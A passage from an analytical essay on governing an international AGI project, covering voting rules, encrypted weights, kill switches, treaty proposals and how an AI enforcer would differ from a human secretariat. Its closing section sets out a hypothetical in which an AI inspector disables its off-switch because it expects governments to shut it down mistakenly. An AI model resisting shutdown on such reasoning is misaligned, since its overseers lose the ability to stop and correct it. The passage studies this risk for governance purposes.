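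Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a project that would build AGI and have a monopoly on the most advanced training. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

| Decision | Who would have to agree |
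|---|---|
| Most decisions | A majority of votes, which the United States would have alone |
| The AI's basic goals, its deployment or the release of its weights | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Decrypting the AI's weights | Two-thirds of the founders, if the encryption is technically feasible |
| Switching off the data centres | Not specified, but every founder's leaders would have access to the kill switches |

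(The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the AI behaves. Each founder would hold an encrypted part of them.)

The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and the other founders 15 percent between them. The United States could block any proposal but would need partners to pass a major decision. If the governments couldn't agree to change the AI's basic goals, the existing goals would stand. An AI that interpreted those goals in a way some governments disliked would then have much the same protection as UNSCOM had in 1998.

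The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares set aside for later members but would not get votes. If they bought all of those shares and only the remaining 77 percent counted, the United States would have about 67.5 percent of the votes and, without that requirement, could rewrite the AI's goals alone.

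The kill switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, so a founder presumably wouldn't need American consent to use one. If each founder could act alone, any of the nine could stop at least part of the AI's work without winning a vote. That power would be stronger than Russia's veto over the North Korea panel, since a founder wouldn't have to wait for a renewal date. But if the founders had to agree first, a split could leave the AI running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the law should settle who may interrupt an AI agent, on what grounds, how others can contest the decision, and who is liable for a wrongful stop.

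In Forethought's plan, governments would still be in charge of enforcement. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers giving AGI a constitution, the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. It warns that such institutions could have extremely persistent effects. If governments could not take that power back, this would be abdication rather than delegation, and the AI's freedom would no longer depend on whether governments agreed with one another.

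*Treaty-Following AI* explores a more modest arrangement in which AI agents obey their own principals unless an instruction would break a designated treaty. Each government could have its own agents, so governments would not need a shared enforcer. If they disagreed about what the treaty meant, they would still need a way to settle whether an agent was right to refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes that governments halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to current, safe uses.

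Diplomats have not yet taken up voting rules. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister said in September 2026 that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI. On 30 November, Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact" in 2027: AI that people can monitor and correct, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit.

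The announcement doesn't propose an enforcement body or specify who could order an AI system to stop. Its first aim is that "AI does what we want", which leaves open what should happen when governments want different things.

### How an AI would differ from a secretariat

A divided board might find an AI enforcer's decisions as hard to reverse as a human secretariat's. The comparison is less certain in other respects.

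Governments could test an AI far more thoroughly than they can test an official. To check for bias, they could give a copy of it the same case a thousand times, changing only the accused country. In Gailmard's model, principals are less tempted to leave audits to one another when audits take fewer resources. But a test is useful only if it reveals how the AI will behave in practice. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

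Security could also make inspection harder. Under Forethought's plan, a founder that wanted to examine the decrypted weights would need at least five of the other eight to agree. The same rule would stop a dissatisfied government from copying the AI and running its own version. Without such protection, leaving would be easier than it is with a human agency, because the copy would have all of the original's abilities from the start. The governments that replaced the North Korea panel had to assemble a new team.

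Retraining could make an AI's autonomy more fragile than a secretariat's. When an agency gets a new head, its staff may keep their old habits for years, but governments that won a vote to retrain an AI could change every copy at once if the training worked. A government might also try to retrain the AI secretly without winning the vote, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

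An AI also has no salary or promotion to lose, so the threat of a sanction might sway it less than it swayed the British and Dutch civil servants. One powerful government might then find it harder to pressure, which would make it more independent than most secretariats. But its training could have biased it towards some principals, like the models that favoured the buyer, even if no government intended this.

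Finally, an AI may have reasons to resist being stopped. In an earlier model, an AI that is unsure what a person wants has reason to let that person switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends that model and shows that this can change when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. Suppose one government gives an AI inspector evidence of a violation, on condition that it doesn't show the other governments. They might vote to shut the inspector down because its accusations look false to them. An inspector that expected this mistake could have a reason to disable the switch, even if it wanted exactly what they wanted.

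The model includes only one person, but rival governments would probably make the problem worse because they would have more secrets to keep from one another. An AI would need electricity and computers, so a government that hosted its data centres might be able to cut it off without a vote, much as countries withdrew their soldiers from the Congo. That would work only if no copies of the AI were running elsewhere.
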